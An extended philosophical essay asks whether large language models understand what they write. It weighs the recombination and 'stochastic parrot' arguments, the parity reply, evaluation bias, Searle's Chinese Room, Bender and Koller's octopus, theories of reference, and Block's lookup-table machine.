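The accounts disagree most clearly when they have to deal with the same answer. Take the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Write the row out and, below it, the same row backwards. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100 and one row makes 5,050. The same argument for a row that ends at n gives n(n + 1)/2. Now suppose that four people all answer 5,050:

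- The reciter has memorised this proof word for word and can't say why any step follows.
- The expert sees the answer at once, as with any evenly spaced row, and can't say how.
- The truster puts 100 into the formula because a teacher said it works.
- The rederiver has forgotten the formula, tries some short rows, and after a quarter of an hour thinks of writing the row backwards.

The next problem for them is 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19. If the sum is written forwards and then backwards underneath, every column adds up to 22, so the five columns make 110 and the answer is half that, 55. The formula gives 15 for n = 5. The expert and the rederiver will get this right, the reciter will not know what to do, and the truster will either say 15 or realise that the formula is for something else. The rederiver can also see why the shortcut does not work for 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, where the columns add up to 17,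 13, 13 and 17.

The table gives a verdict for each requirement, in the order in which the accounts appeared above:

| Requirement | Reciter | Expert | Truster | Rederiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps how the facts connect | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Can say what a change would do | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can explain it and apply it to new cases | No | Only apply it | No | Yes |
| Foresees results without calculating | No | Yes | Partly | Not until the end |
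| Generates a lot from a small store | Barely | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Has one procedure that covers many cases | No | Probably | Yes, for rows from 1 | Yes |
| Could rebuild it after deletion | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |

On the LessWrong post's view, it would matter how the answer fits with everything else these people believe, and we can't tell that from one row of numbers.

The reciter does poorly on every account. Wilkenfeld knew a real one, a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof in logic to be quick in an exam, and who would have been lost after forgetting a single step. The rederiver does well on every account except de Regt's, the only one on which slowness is a fault. For a quarter of an hour, the rederiver can't tell whether the total for a row twice as long will be double or four times as much.

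The truster does better than one might expect. The formula is a compact representation that yields endless correct totals, and a truster who knows some algebra can see from it that doubling a long row roughly quadruples the total. For Wilkenfeld, the setting determines which information counts. The formula may be enough for counting tins in a triangular stack, but it generates nothing useful on an exam about proofs. Beckmann and Queloz speak of a model that discovers a procedure, whereas the truster was only given one.

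Hills thinks it is difficult or impossible for the teacher to pass on understanding along with the formula, because understanding is a skill and people can't acquire a skill by being told about it. Grimm's counterexample is a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic". You understand perfectly well why they were late, because you already knew how traffic delays people. By the same reasoning, a truster who is comfortable with adding columns might need to hear only "write it backwards" to understand the formula.

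The accounts disagree about whether an expert can understand something without being able to explain it. A chicken-sexer can know the sex of a chick without being able to give any reasons, but Linda Zagzebski thinks it much less plausible that someone could understand the Civil War without being able to explain any of it. Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate. The patients with severe aphasia support Grimm, since they could find number rules that they could hardly have put into words. If they understood the rules, being able to state an explanation is good evidence of understanding but not part of it.

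### What one can do, how one does it and where it came from

Hills and de Regt judge understanding by what a person can do. Their requirements don't depend on how quickly the person reaches an answer, except that de Regt requires reaching it without an exact calculation. Wilkenfeld, and Beckmann and Queloz, also consider what produces the answer. On their accounts, a person who gets a thousand totals from a thousand stored records does worse than one who gets the same totals from a single procedure. Someone who learned a proof from a book would pass Yudkowsky's test if they could now find the proof again without the book, even though the test sounds like a question about where a belief came from.

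Philosophers disagree about whether someone can come to understand a subject by luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn the mistakes in a history book about the Comanche into truths. He says the reader understands the subject as long as the reader's beliefs are true and fit the reader's evidence, however unlikely the accident. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues instead that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can rule it out in the same way. Pritchard and Hills take a position in between. If most of your neighbours have false but plausible stories about a house fire and you happen to ask the one who knows about the wiring, they say you understand why the house burned down but were too lucky to know it.

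Training on text that other people wrote is not the kind of luck that troubles Grimm, so this dispute affects language models less than the one about what produces the answer. Suppose a second expert has memorised the totals of a million rows and also sees each answer at once. The two experts give the same answers to any question on the list. Someone who follows Hills can tell them apart only by finding a row that is not on the list, while someone who follows Wilkenfeld could also look at what each expert has stored.

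## The argument that recombining is not understanding

Someone who thinks that a language model is like the expert with a million memorised totals might argue as follows:

1. A language model only recombines its training data.
2. Recombining stored material is not understanding.
3. So a language model does not understand what it writes.

The word "only" matters, because a model might recombine its training data and also do something else that counts as understanding. Anyone who accepts the second premise and thinks people sometimes understand things must also think that people do something other than recombine when they understand. Critics seldom spell out this contrast or offer evidence for it.

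### Parrots, regurgitation and retrieval

The best-known phrase for this argument, "stochastic parrot", comes from a paper that is mostly about the costs and biases of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to the probability that they go together and "without any reference to meaning".

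They give two reasons for denying that such a system understands, and neither has much to do with stitching. The first is that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. The second is that people write with intentions and with some idea of what their readers know, while a model has neither, so readers supply the intentions out of habit. When two researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, the beginning of a text about a Russian mercenary group, it continued with a detailed career for the group's leader. Bender and her co-authors think such text seems coherent only because readers treat it as though someone meant it. Neither objection would apply to a system that knew what its phrases meant and why it was using them, however much it copied. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) grants that the distribution of words in text gives a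 clue to which words are similar in meaning, but says it gives "nothing like understanding".

In *Partial Regurgitation and how LLMs really work*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses more on copying. He was answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said that the networks can't be pasting together text from the web because they store weights, not text. Marcus replied that copying need not be word for word. Google's AI had suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make it tackier, and a Reddit user had once jokingly recommended the same amount of Elmer's glue for the same purpose. Marcus compares this to a student plagiarising by changing a few words. He writes that such output, however fluent, "does not, and will not ever, constitute genuine comprehension".

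The glue answer is good evidence that Google's system reworded a joke without understanding it. It is weaker evidence about what language models have stored, because Google's AI answers also draw on search results, and the joke may have been in those results.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a more cautious claim, a working hypothesis about reasoning models. He thinks the way developers train these models makes describing the steps to an answer much harder for them than guessing the answer. In 2025 his laboratory found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when the researchers replaced its correct working with wrong or irrelevant text. A year earlier, researchers at New York University had found that rows of dots could replace a written chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, which describes both results, Kambhampati thinks models have improved so much at mathematics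 and programming because computers can check the answers in these subjects. He says this lets a model absorb many examples of steps that lead to correct answers without learning a general method.

Both results count against reading a chain of thought as a record of reasoning, but they don't show that the model is retrieving anything. A row of dots contains nothing that could prompt the model to recall an answer. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, note that the model in the New York experiment needed either the dots or the written steps to do the task. They think this makes it more likely that the model was calculating in some way that people don't.

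The fullest recent case against the models concerns abduction, or inferring a likely cause from its effects, as when you come home to a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to do this. In their example, someone asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model answers that the battery may be weak or the oil too thick, then adds that the battery is the likelier cause based on the person's description. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model has absorbed many such explanations and picked up the pattern that people usually end by choosing one, so it writes a probable explanation rather than looking for the best one, as a mechanic does.

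Floridi and colleagues see two limits in particular. A model can remix, rephrase and build on its training data, but any gaps and biases in the data will carry over. It also can't tell whether it is right. The car conversation illustrates the second limit well, because the person in it gave the model no description to work from. But they wrote the conversation themselves, so it shows what they think models do and gives a reader who doubts them no reason to be persuaded.

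### What counts as recombining

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a scale of plagiarism in a post that the SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio. A careless plagiarist copies a sentence such as "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell." A more careful one replaces "powerhouse" with "energy dynamo", and a still more careful one also restructures the sentence. The most careful plagiarist keeps only the concept and understands it well enough to put it in any words, which nobody calls plagiarism.

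We could describe all four as recombining something they have read. Marcus's glue example belongs near the careless end, where we would naturally say the writer has understood nothing. If critics mean this kind of recombining, they are wrong about much of what current models produce. OpenAI's model could not have found its unit distance proof by rewording an existing one, since nobody had proved the result and Erdős had conjectured the opposite.

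A critic can reply that the proof is still a recombination, because the model combined methods that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew. Models probably do recombine in this broad sense, perhaps in everything they write. But if recombining is defined this broadly, it is hard to see why it should rule out understanding. Mathematicians also prove theorems by applying known methods where nobody had thought to use them, and a student who adds 36 and 59 by carrying is combining a remembered procedure with remembered sums.

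The argument that models don't understand because they only recombine is invalid if "recombine" changes meaning between its premises. The premise that models only recombine is most plausible if the word covers almost any use of what one has learned, while the premise that recombining isn't understanding is most plausible if it means shuffling phrases.

Kambhampati's view suggests an intermediate meaning of "recombining". A model might match a new problem to similar ones and stitch together steps that usually go with them, without having a method that works for the whole class. Both premises would then be somewhat plausible, since a person who did arithmetic this way would not understand it very well. But on this reading, the claim that models only recombine is a specific claim about how they work, and researchers have to test it. Kambhampati says only that models are probably not learning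 the general method most of the time.

Critics sometimes argue that a model trained only to predict the next token can't do anything more sophisticated than string together likely words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that a simple goal can produce complicated means. Evolution favours creatures that survive and reproduce, and has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. Similarly, a network might predict text better if it learned some arithmetic. The comparison shows only that this is possible. Whether it has happened in a particular model depends on that model's weights. It did happen in the small network that Beckmann and Queloz describe, which first stored its training examples and then developed a general procedure.

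Floridi and colleagues accept that models can recombine familiar pieces in new ways and say this puts them on a continuum with simpler systems. They call this recombination statistical inference, not understanding. When a model does better than people on a test, they suggest that it may have encountered many similar problems, or "underlying patterns" that apply to them. But teachers hope their students will learn the pattern underlying a set of problems and use it on new ones.

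Floridi and colleagues should also say in advance what evidence would change their minds. If they attribute every success to patterns in the training data and treat every failure as a lack of understanding, no result could count in a model's favour. Hahn and Chater warned psychologists against the reverse mistake of excusing every failure.

### The parity reply

Alexander wrote his post to defend GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that wrote passable fantasy battle scenes. A machine learning researcher had told him it was just a pattern matcher that blends up the internet and serves the resulting "slurry". Alexander thought GPT-2 had read many battle scenes, boiled them down to the idea of a battle scene, and built a new one from that idea, and that people do the same. "We're all blending experience into a slurry," he wrote, though some blend it more finely than others.

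Behind the joke is an argument, often called the parity reply:

- People sometimes understand what they say and do.
- In at least some of those cases, they are recombining stored material.
- So recombining stored material does not rule out understanding.

One case of someone who understands while recombining stored knowledge is enough to answer this argument, and there are many. Chess masters rely on remembered patterns, and the molecular biologists whom Dunbar recorded explained new results by comparing them with familiar experiments. A critic would have to say either that none of these people understood what they were doing or that they were not recombining. The second claim requires a narrow sense of "recombining", and in that sense models often don't recombine either.

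Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that GPT-2 and people do the same thing and differ only in how well they do it. The post doesn't establish this, which would take evidence about what happens inside people and the model. The parity reply works without the stronger claim.

Kempt and Lavie offer a newer version, which applies to reasoning. They point out that children learn to reason largely by imitating others, and that adults often use shortcuts they couldn't justify. Most people, most of the time, don't reason as Aristotle, Newton or the mathematician Terence Tao did. Kempt and Lavie therefore think it odd to say that a model reasons only if it works from an understanding of principles. On their view, reasoning means solving problems or producing new information by one's own intellectual abilities, and a system can do that by imitating how people think aloud and then working from the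 text it has produced. They accept that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier models, but argue that it no longer fits, because parrots don't learn anything from what they have just said. They also worry that people who think of the models as parrots will underestimate the risks of using them.

But Kempt and Lavie don't conclude that models understand. They think the models' reasoning is brittle because the models lack common sense and contact with the world. They use the comparison with people to show that someone can reason about a subject without understanding it. The truster, who gets 5,050 from a formula on a teacher's word, is an example. If a defender of the models says "people do that too," a critic can reply that when people do it, they don't understand either.

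The parity reply therefore defeats the argument in the form given above, because it shows that recombining is compatible with understanding. It gives no reason, though, to think that a language model understands. A poet understands words first heard from others, but this doesn't show that a parrot understands the words it has heard.

### What people may have that models lack

Critics can accept that people recombine stored knowledge and still argue that understanding requires more. On this view, people who understand something have an extra ability, or a different kind of material to work with, that models lack.

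One suggestion is that people recombine experience, while models recombine text. When we see smoke, we infer that there is a fire, whereas Floridi and colleagues say that a model given the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire" because the two often occur together as effect and cause. Similarly, a person has pushed a cup off a table and watched it fall, but a model has only been trained on sentences about such events. Bender makes the related point that babies need to interact with people to learn a language and don't learn one just from exposure to television or radio.

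If this is right, the problem is the material models work with, and it would remain even if they never recombined anything. This is a separate argument, about whether words can have meaning for a system that knows only words. As a reply to parity, it works best for subjects like smoke and cups. People learn about prime numbers or the American Civil War mostly from what others say and write, and some of them understand these subjects well. Floridi and colleagues also limit their argument to text-only models, and Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most capable models now process images, sound or video too.

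Critics also point out that people learn from much less material. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear about 73 million in ten years. A model that is trained on ten trillion words gets more than 100,000 times as many. Lake's participants worked out the meanings of invented words from 14 examples, while his networks failed after about 700 passes through the same examples.

This is a real difference in how people and models learn. But a student who needed a thousand exercises to grasp long division may understand it just as well as one who needed ten. The amount of material matters more as evidence of understanding. Someone who can answer many new questions after seeing very few examples can't have memorised the answers, so we have good reason to think they have learned something general. It is much harder to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on trillions of words.

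The third suggestion, that people can check what they think and revise it, comes closest to Kambhampati's own standard for reasoning. Floridi and colleagues put it in terms of discovery and justification. Scientists come up with a hypothesis and then test it, but a language model does only the first. It will also offer an explanation where a careful person would say they need more information. They think this happens because the model's task is to produce a plausible continuation, and an explanation nearly always sounds more plausible than "I don't know".

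Floridi and colleagues grant that people make mistakes too, but say people have safeguards, including new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny and debate. Most of these come from outside a person's head. Only 9% of students solved Wason's card task alone, while 75% of groups did. Floridi and colleagues mention that developers can connect a model to outside sources that check its answers, but they think this "only proves the point". By the same reasoning, a physicist who needs an experiment to find out whether a hypothesis is true would lack the ability to justify it.

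People can also check their own work without help, and Floridi and colleagues disagree with Kempt and Lavie about whether AI models can. Kempt and Lavie say that reasoning models can find and correct mistakes in their own intermediate text, although a mistake that goes unnoticed will spoil everything after it. The unit distance proof supports them, because it would be very hard to write a long and correct proof of a new result without catching errors along the way. Bubeck indicated to Quanta Magazine that the model found the proof without Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI keeps the model's raw working private, so outsiders can't see how often it made mistakes or how it found them.

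Each suggestion gives the critic a better argument than the one that opened this section. A critic could say, for example, that understanding requires being able to check one's beliefs, and that models can't do this. But that argument doesn't depend on recombining. The critic has to show that the ability is necessary for understanding and that models lack it, and should expect the answer to change as models change.

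### Judging machines by an idealised person

In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Raphaël Millière applies it to grammar in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Researchers who assume that people know the grammar of their language will blame people's mistakes on tiredness or inattention, but may credit a model with the same knowledge only if it makes hardly any mistakes. To treat both fairly, Millière suggests that researchers discount some of a model's errors too if something can interfere with its knowledge as tiredness can with a person's. If people's knowledge is closer to their performance than linguists tend to think, researchers should instead count people's errors as well.

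Evenness is a good test of whether critics hold people to the standard they set for machines. *Language models and psychological sciences* notes that an AI researcher may assume people make no errors in deciding whether a number is even, although about 20% of people think that 400 is more even than 798. Many critics would take the same answer from a model as proof that it had no idea what "even" means, but few would conclude this about the people who gave it.

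Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers usually apply Chomsky's distinction between knowledge and performance to language models in only one direction. Researchers accept that a person can perform well without the relevant knowledge, or badly despite having it. When they test a language model, they are quick to suspect that its success is a trick but slow to suspect that its failure has an incidental cause.

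People sometimes get more help than language models when the two are compared. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

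In other cases, one process in a network interferes with another. A small network that learned clock-style addition, like the one Beckmann and Queloz describe, had already formed its general procedure while still giving wrong answers to new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier got in the way. Its results improved only after further training removed them. The network was much like the people who could state the rule for even numbers but still called 798 odd. If those people know the rule, it is hard to deny that the network had the procedure.

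Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model can't really have an ability if it works differently from a person. They judge competence by how general the model's method is. A network that stored a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a network with a general method for adding would be competent, even if no person has ever added that way.

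Keller and Eisenmann think the double standard comes from a belief that a creature either has a mental ability in full or lacks it. Their example is a changed version of a standard test of whether someone can track what other people believe. In the original, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In the changed version the bag is transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account. Tomer Ullman concluded that language models probably can't track other people's beliefs. If abilities come in degrees, as they do among people, the failure shows that GPT-3.5 had the ability to a lesser degree, or that it knew too little about transparent bags. Later researchers found that models made far fewer of these errors when the story included the fact that the person could see inside.

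### Scoring models too generously

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, defend an earlier study in which three language models did little better than chance when asked whether sentences were grammatical, and often changed their answers. Hu and colleagues had re-examined the models by putting the sentences in pairs and checking which of the two each model gave a higher probability. By this measure, the models largely agreed with people. Leivada and colleagues object that this is a different task, because the original study asked the models to judge each sentence by itself.

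Suppose a student sees "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and thinks both are fine, but slightly prefers the first. The student will get one of them wrong if asked about each separately, but will get full marks if asked to choose between them. If a study asks people to judge single sentences but gives models pairs, the comparison will favour the models.

Yet Millière and Rathkopf praise the same kind of measurement. They say that having to judge a sentence explicitly is an extra demand, unrelated to whether a system can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both sides want people and models to be tested under equal conditions, and researchers could partly achieve this by giving people the pairs as well. The remaining disagreement is about what it takes to know a grammar. If it requires being able to say that a single sentence is wrong, then preferring one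 sentence to another isn't enough. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether an expert can understand something without being able to explain it.

A test can also mark a model down for reasoning more logically than people do. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one item, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question is whether it is true that Paul got 50€. Strictly, Mary's words leave this open, since she didn't say what would happen if Paul didn't mow the lawn. But people usually take such a promise to mean "only if", and the researchers counted "no" as the right answer.

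In another item, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The right answer was that there is pizza, because John's appetite doesn't affect whether it is there. People drew inferences of this kind in all four languages. Some models followed the strict logic of "if" and missed them, while others applied one reading to every sentence. Neither the newer reasoning models nor the commercial ones did reliably better than the rest.

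Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models are accurate at the literal meaning of "if" but don't yet reason as people do. This matters to anyone who wants a system to understand an ordinary promise. But the standard here is what people usually infer, so the result shouldn't be treated as a general verdict on reasoning. In Wason's card task, the standard is strict logic, and a person who reads "if" as "if and only if", as people do with Mary's promise, gets the wrong answer.

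## Arguments from meaning and from a stored table of answers

Even if people only ever recombined what they have stored, and the parity reply therefore held for everything they say, some critics would still deny that language models understand anything. Most of these critics argue that the words a model handles mean nothing to it. Another argument is about how a system arrives at its answers, and uses the example of a machine that looks up every reply in a table.

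### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate it, but these programs could answer "no" because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories. The philosopher Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that they understood nothing.

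Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. The rules tell Searle which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes, and eventually the replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle doesn't know that the people outside call these exchanges "questions" and "answers", and doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

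Searle later gave a more formal version, which SIUE's *Searle*, a university teaching page, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Programs are syntactic, which means that they handle symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not enough to produce contents.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room supports the third premise. Many researchers gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argued that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responded by imagining that he had memorised all the rules and symbols and worked outdoors. He argued that nothing in the system would then be outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

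Defenders of the systems reply can say that there are now two systems in one head, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if taking in and giving out information were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too.

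Searle is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. But the reply only has to show that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle the matter, and it does, because a person can contain a process without having access to everything the process does. The Chinese room story also makes the work seem much simpler than it would be. If a large language model needs a trillion multiplications to produce one token, someone doing one a second would need about 32,000 years per token. Speed may make no difference to the principle, as Searle would say, but we should be less confident in our intuition about what such a system as a whole could understand.

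Searle says that machines can think, because brains are machines that do. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's physical powers, as photosynthesis depends on chemistry, and that only experiments could show whether other materials have those powers. He argues that a simulation of the brain would not understand just by being a simulation, even if it copied the firing of every nerve cell. He imagines a person opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that matches a Chinese speaker's brain, and thinks that neither the person nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

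### The octopus on the telegraph line

Searle's argument covers any program, however its makers produced it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower claim about systems that learn only by predicting text. By meaning, they mean the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is about something outside language. When you say "Open the window!", you want something to happen to a window. Their argument has three steps:

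- Learning a language's meanings requires learning how its expressions relate to things outside language.
- Text used for predicting the next word contains only the expressions.
- Expressions alone don't give a learner enough to work out the relation.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what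 to say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus, however, has read only the small talk of two people, whereas a language model trains on survival guides, physics textbooks and many accounts of meeting bears. What people write about bears depends partly on what bears are like, so the text carries information about bears as well as about the word "bear". Current models usually give sensible advice when someone describes such an emergency.

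Bender's point about readers supplying the intentions also explains why "Cool idea, great job!" seems meaningful to A. But if a model's instructions for building a catapult succeed, the reader's imagination doesn't explain the success, because a generous reading can't make a bad catapult work. Bender and Koller also say that the octopus will "eventually" give itself away. Without a limit on how long this may take, a critic could always say that a successful model has not yet met the right question.

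Their definition of meaning can also be disputed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the "stochastic parrot" argument depends on a theory in which words get their meaning from things outside language. On a rival theory, a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. For example, part of the meaning of "dog" is that a dog is an animal. Text is full of such connections, so a model could learn this kind of meaning from it. Freire and colleagues doubt that this rival theory fits language models, because the connections a model learns may not resemble the reasoning the theory describes.

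The rival theory also has a problem, which Bender and Koller take from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. This illustrates the problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for, which researchers call symbol grounding.

### The ant and the name "Peano"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would say that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it knows nothing about him. Putnam used the example to put a condition on reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states this condition as the premise that a term refers to something only if there is an appropriate causal connection between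 them. A critic can add that a model trained on text has had no contact with Churchill, apples or anything else, and conclude that its words refer to nothing.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept the condition but not the conclusion. In their version, ants happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke sends you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Yet Luke has never met Peano, and his only belief about Peano, which comes from the one short article he has read, is true of Gödel instead.

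So Luke can't be referring to Peano by means of accurate beliefs or experience. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Putnam and Saul Kripke, say that the history of the word connects him to Peano, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the same way, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "beech", they are mistaken. They could not be mistaken unless "beech" referred to beeches even when they said it.

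Language models are trained on text written by people who were referring to Peano, so a model may be connected to him in the way Luke is. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. One reason to doubt that it does is that a speaker may need to intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that young children refer to things without being able to say anything about reference, so the intention required must be minimal. They leave open whether models have it.

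Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. Izzy's only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages. If Izzy learned to converse and wrote "Get me out of here!", few people would compare this to marks made by ants. But Izzy is human, and we may assume that Izzy has wants and intentions, while critics doubt that a model has them.

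Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something takes far less than understanding it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him and perhaps not knowing what it means for arithmetic to be incomplete. The name in a library book also refers to Peano, and nobody thinks the book understands the name. Like the parity reply, their argument removes a reason to deny that models understand but gives no reason to think they do.

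### Instrumental knowledge and seven fault lines

Some recent critics allow that language models have something like knowledge. According to Freire and colleagues, Yildirim and Paul call it "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without the grounded concepts that people have. Other cognitive scientists, including Goddu, replied that even this is too generous and that models "don't know anything" in the human sense. Both sides agree that the models make useful predictions and lack human knowledge, so much of the disagreement is about which word to use.

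Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people judge by drawing on contact with the world, memories of events, goals, causal reasoning and a sense of their own uncertainty. In their view, a language model has only statistical patterns in text, so its output sounds like judgment but is not. They describe a model's answer as a random walk from word to word, guided by probabilities.

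That description leaves out how the model computes the probabilities, which is the part in dispute. One could also assign probabilities to the next word a person will say without learning anything about whether the person is thinking.

Some of their comparisons are also uneven. They say that a model given the transcript of a conversation may miss sarcasm or a threat that a person would notice at once from the speaker's voice and posture, but a person given only the transcript would lack those cues too. Their claim that models have no sense of their own uncertainty is easier to test. If a model is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, and less often when it says it is less sure, its statements carry information about its reliability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard phrases such as "I'm not sure" as mere linguistic constructions, and say that neither scale nor higher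 scores will close the gap. On that view, it is hard to see what a model could say that would count as evidence of a sense of uncertainty.

### What images and actions add

Training on pictures as well as text matters most for Bender and Koller's argument. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their claim doesn't cover a model that has learned to match the word "coconut" with photographs of coconuts. Unlike the octopus, such a model could pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

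Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the relation between its inputs and outputs, and imagine a model trained only on code, without the results of running it. Developers now reward models for writing code that passes tests, so these models also learn from what the code does. For programs at least, training supplies both the code and its meaning, without a camera or a body.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that models given pictures still have only second-hand access to the world, because they receive processed data and don't explore. Processing alone can't be the problem, since the human brain receives nerve signals, not the objects themselves. Exploration seems a better criterion, because someone can test a guess about what a cup will do by pushing it but not by only looking at pictures of cups. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine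 understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. A robot controlled by a language model would be closer to meeting this condition, though people might disagree about how close.

None of this persuades Searle, who considered a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. He imagines that some of the Chinese symbols entering the room come from the camera and that some of those going out drive the motors. The person in the room knows neither fact and is still matching shapes. Searle also notes that people who appeal to a robot have already conceded that handling symbols is not enough by itself for understanding.

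### A machine that looks up every reply

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an extreme case, an imaginary machine that converses only by looking up stored replies. A large team of programmers goes through every conversation that two people could type in an hour and stores in the machine those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When you answer, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

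Block argues that this machine would reply as sensibly as a person for an hour, whatever you typed, but would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply in advance. So sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces them also matters. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we can't judge the copier's chess ability from them.

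Like Millière and Rathkopf, Block doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If Martians behaved like us, he would not call them unintelligent just because they processed information differently. His argument rules out only some ways of producing replies, most clearly looking them all up.

No one could build the machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words, the example in Aalto University's *Probabilities and Language*, allows 100 million strings of two words and 10,000^20, or 10^80, strings of 20 words. That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but leaving them out still leaves far too many. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that only 10^15 of them make sense. That still allows 10^90 conversations of six sentences, and 10^1500 conversations of 100 sentences, which would take about an hour.

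Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. At a normal speaking rate, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber allows one bit of storage in every cube of space 1.6 × 10^-35 metres wide, far more than is realistic. The speed of light limits the size of the store, since the machine has to fetch its replies in time, so the table would run out after about 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would last less than six seconds.

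The same formula applies to language models. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. A table of that size would cover less than three seconds of talk, or about nine words. A model that can hold a conversation for an hour must therefore store something far more compact than a table of conversations and compute its replies from that. It could still have memorised the answers to common questions, because there are relatively few of them.

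Block answers the objection about size by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good reply for his purpose, which is to refute the idea that being intelligent simply means being able to reply sensibly, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means. But someone who wants to know whether an actual language model is a lookup table can rely on Shieber's calculation.

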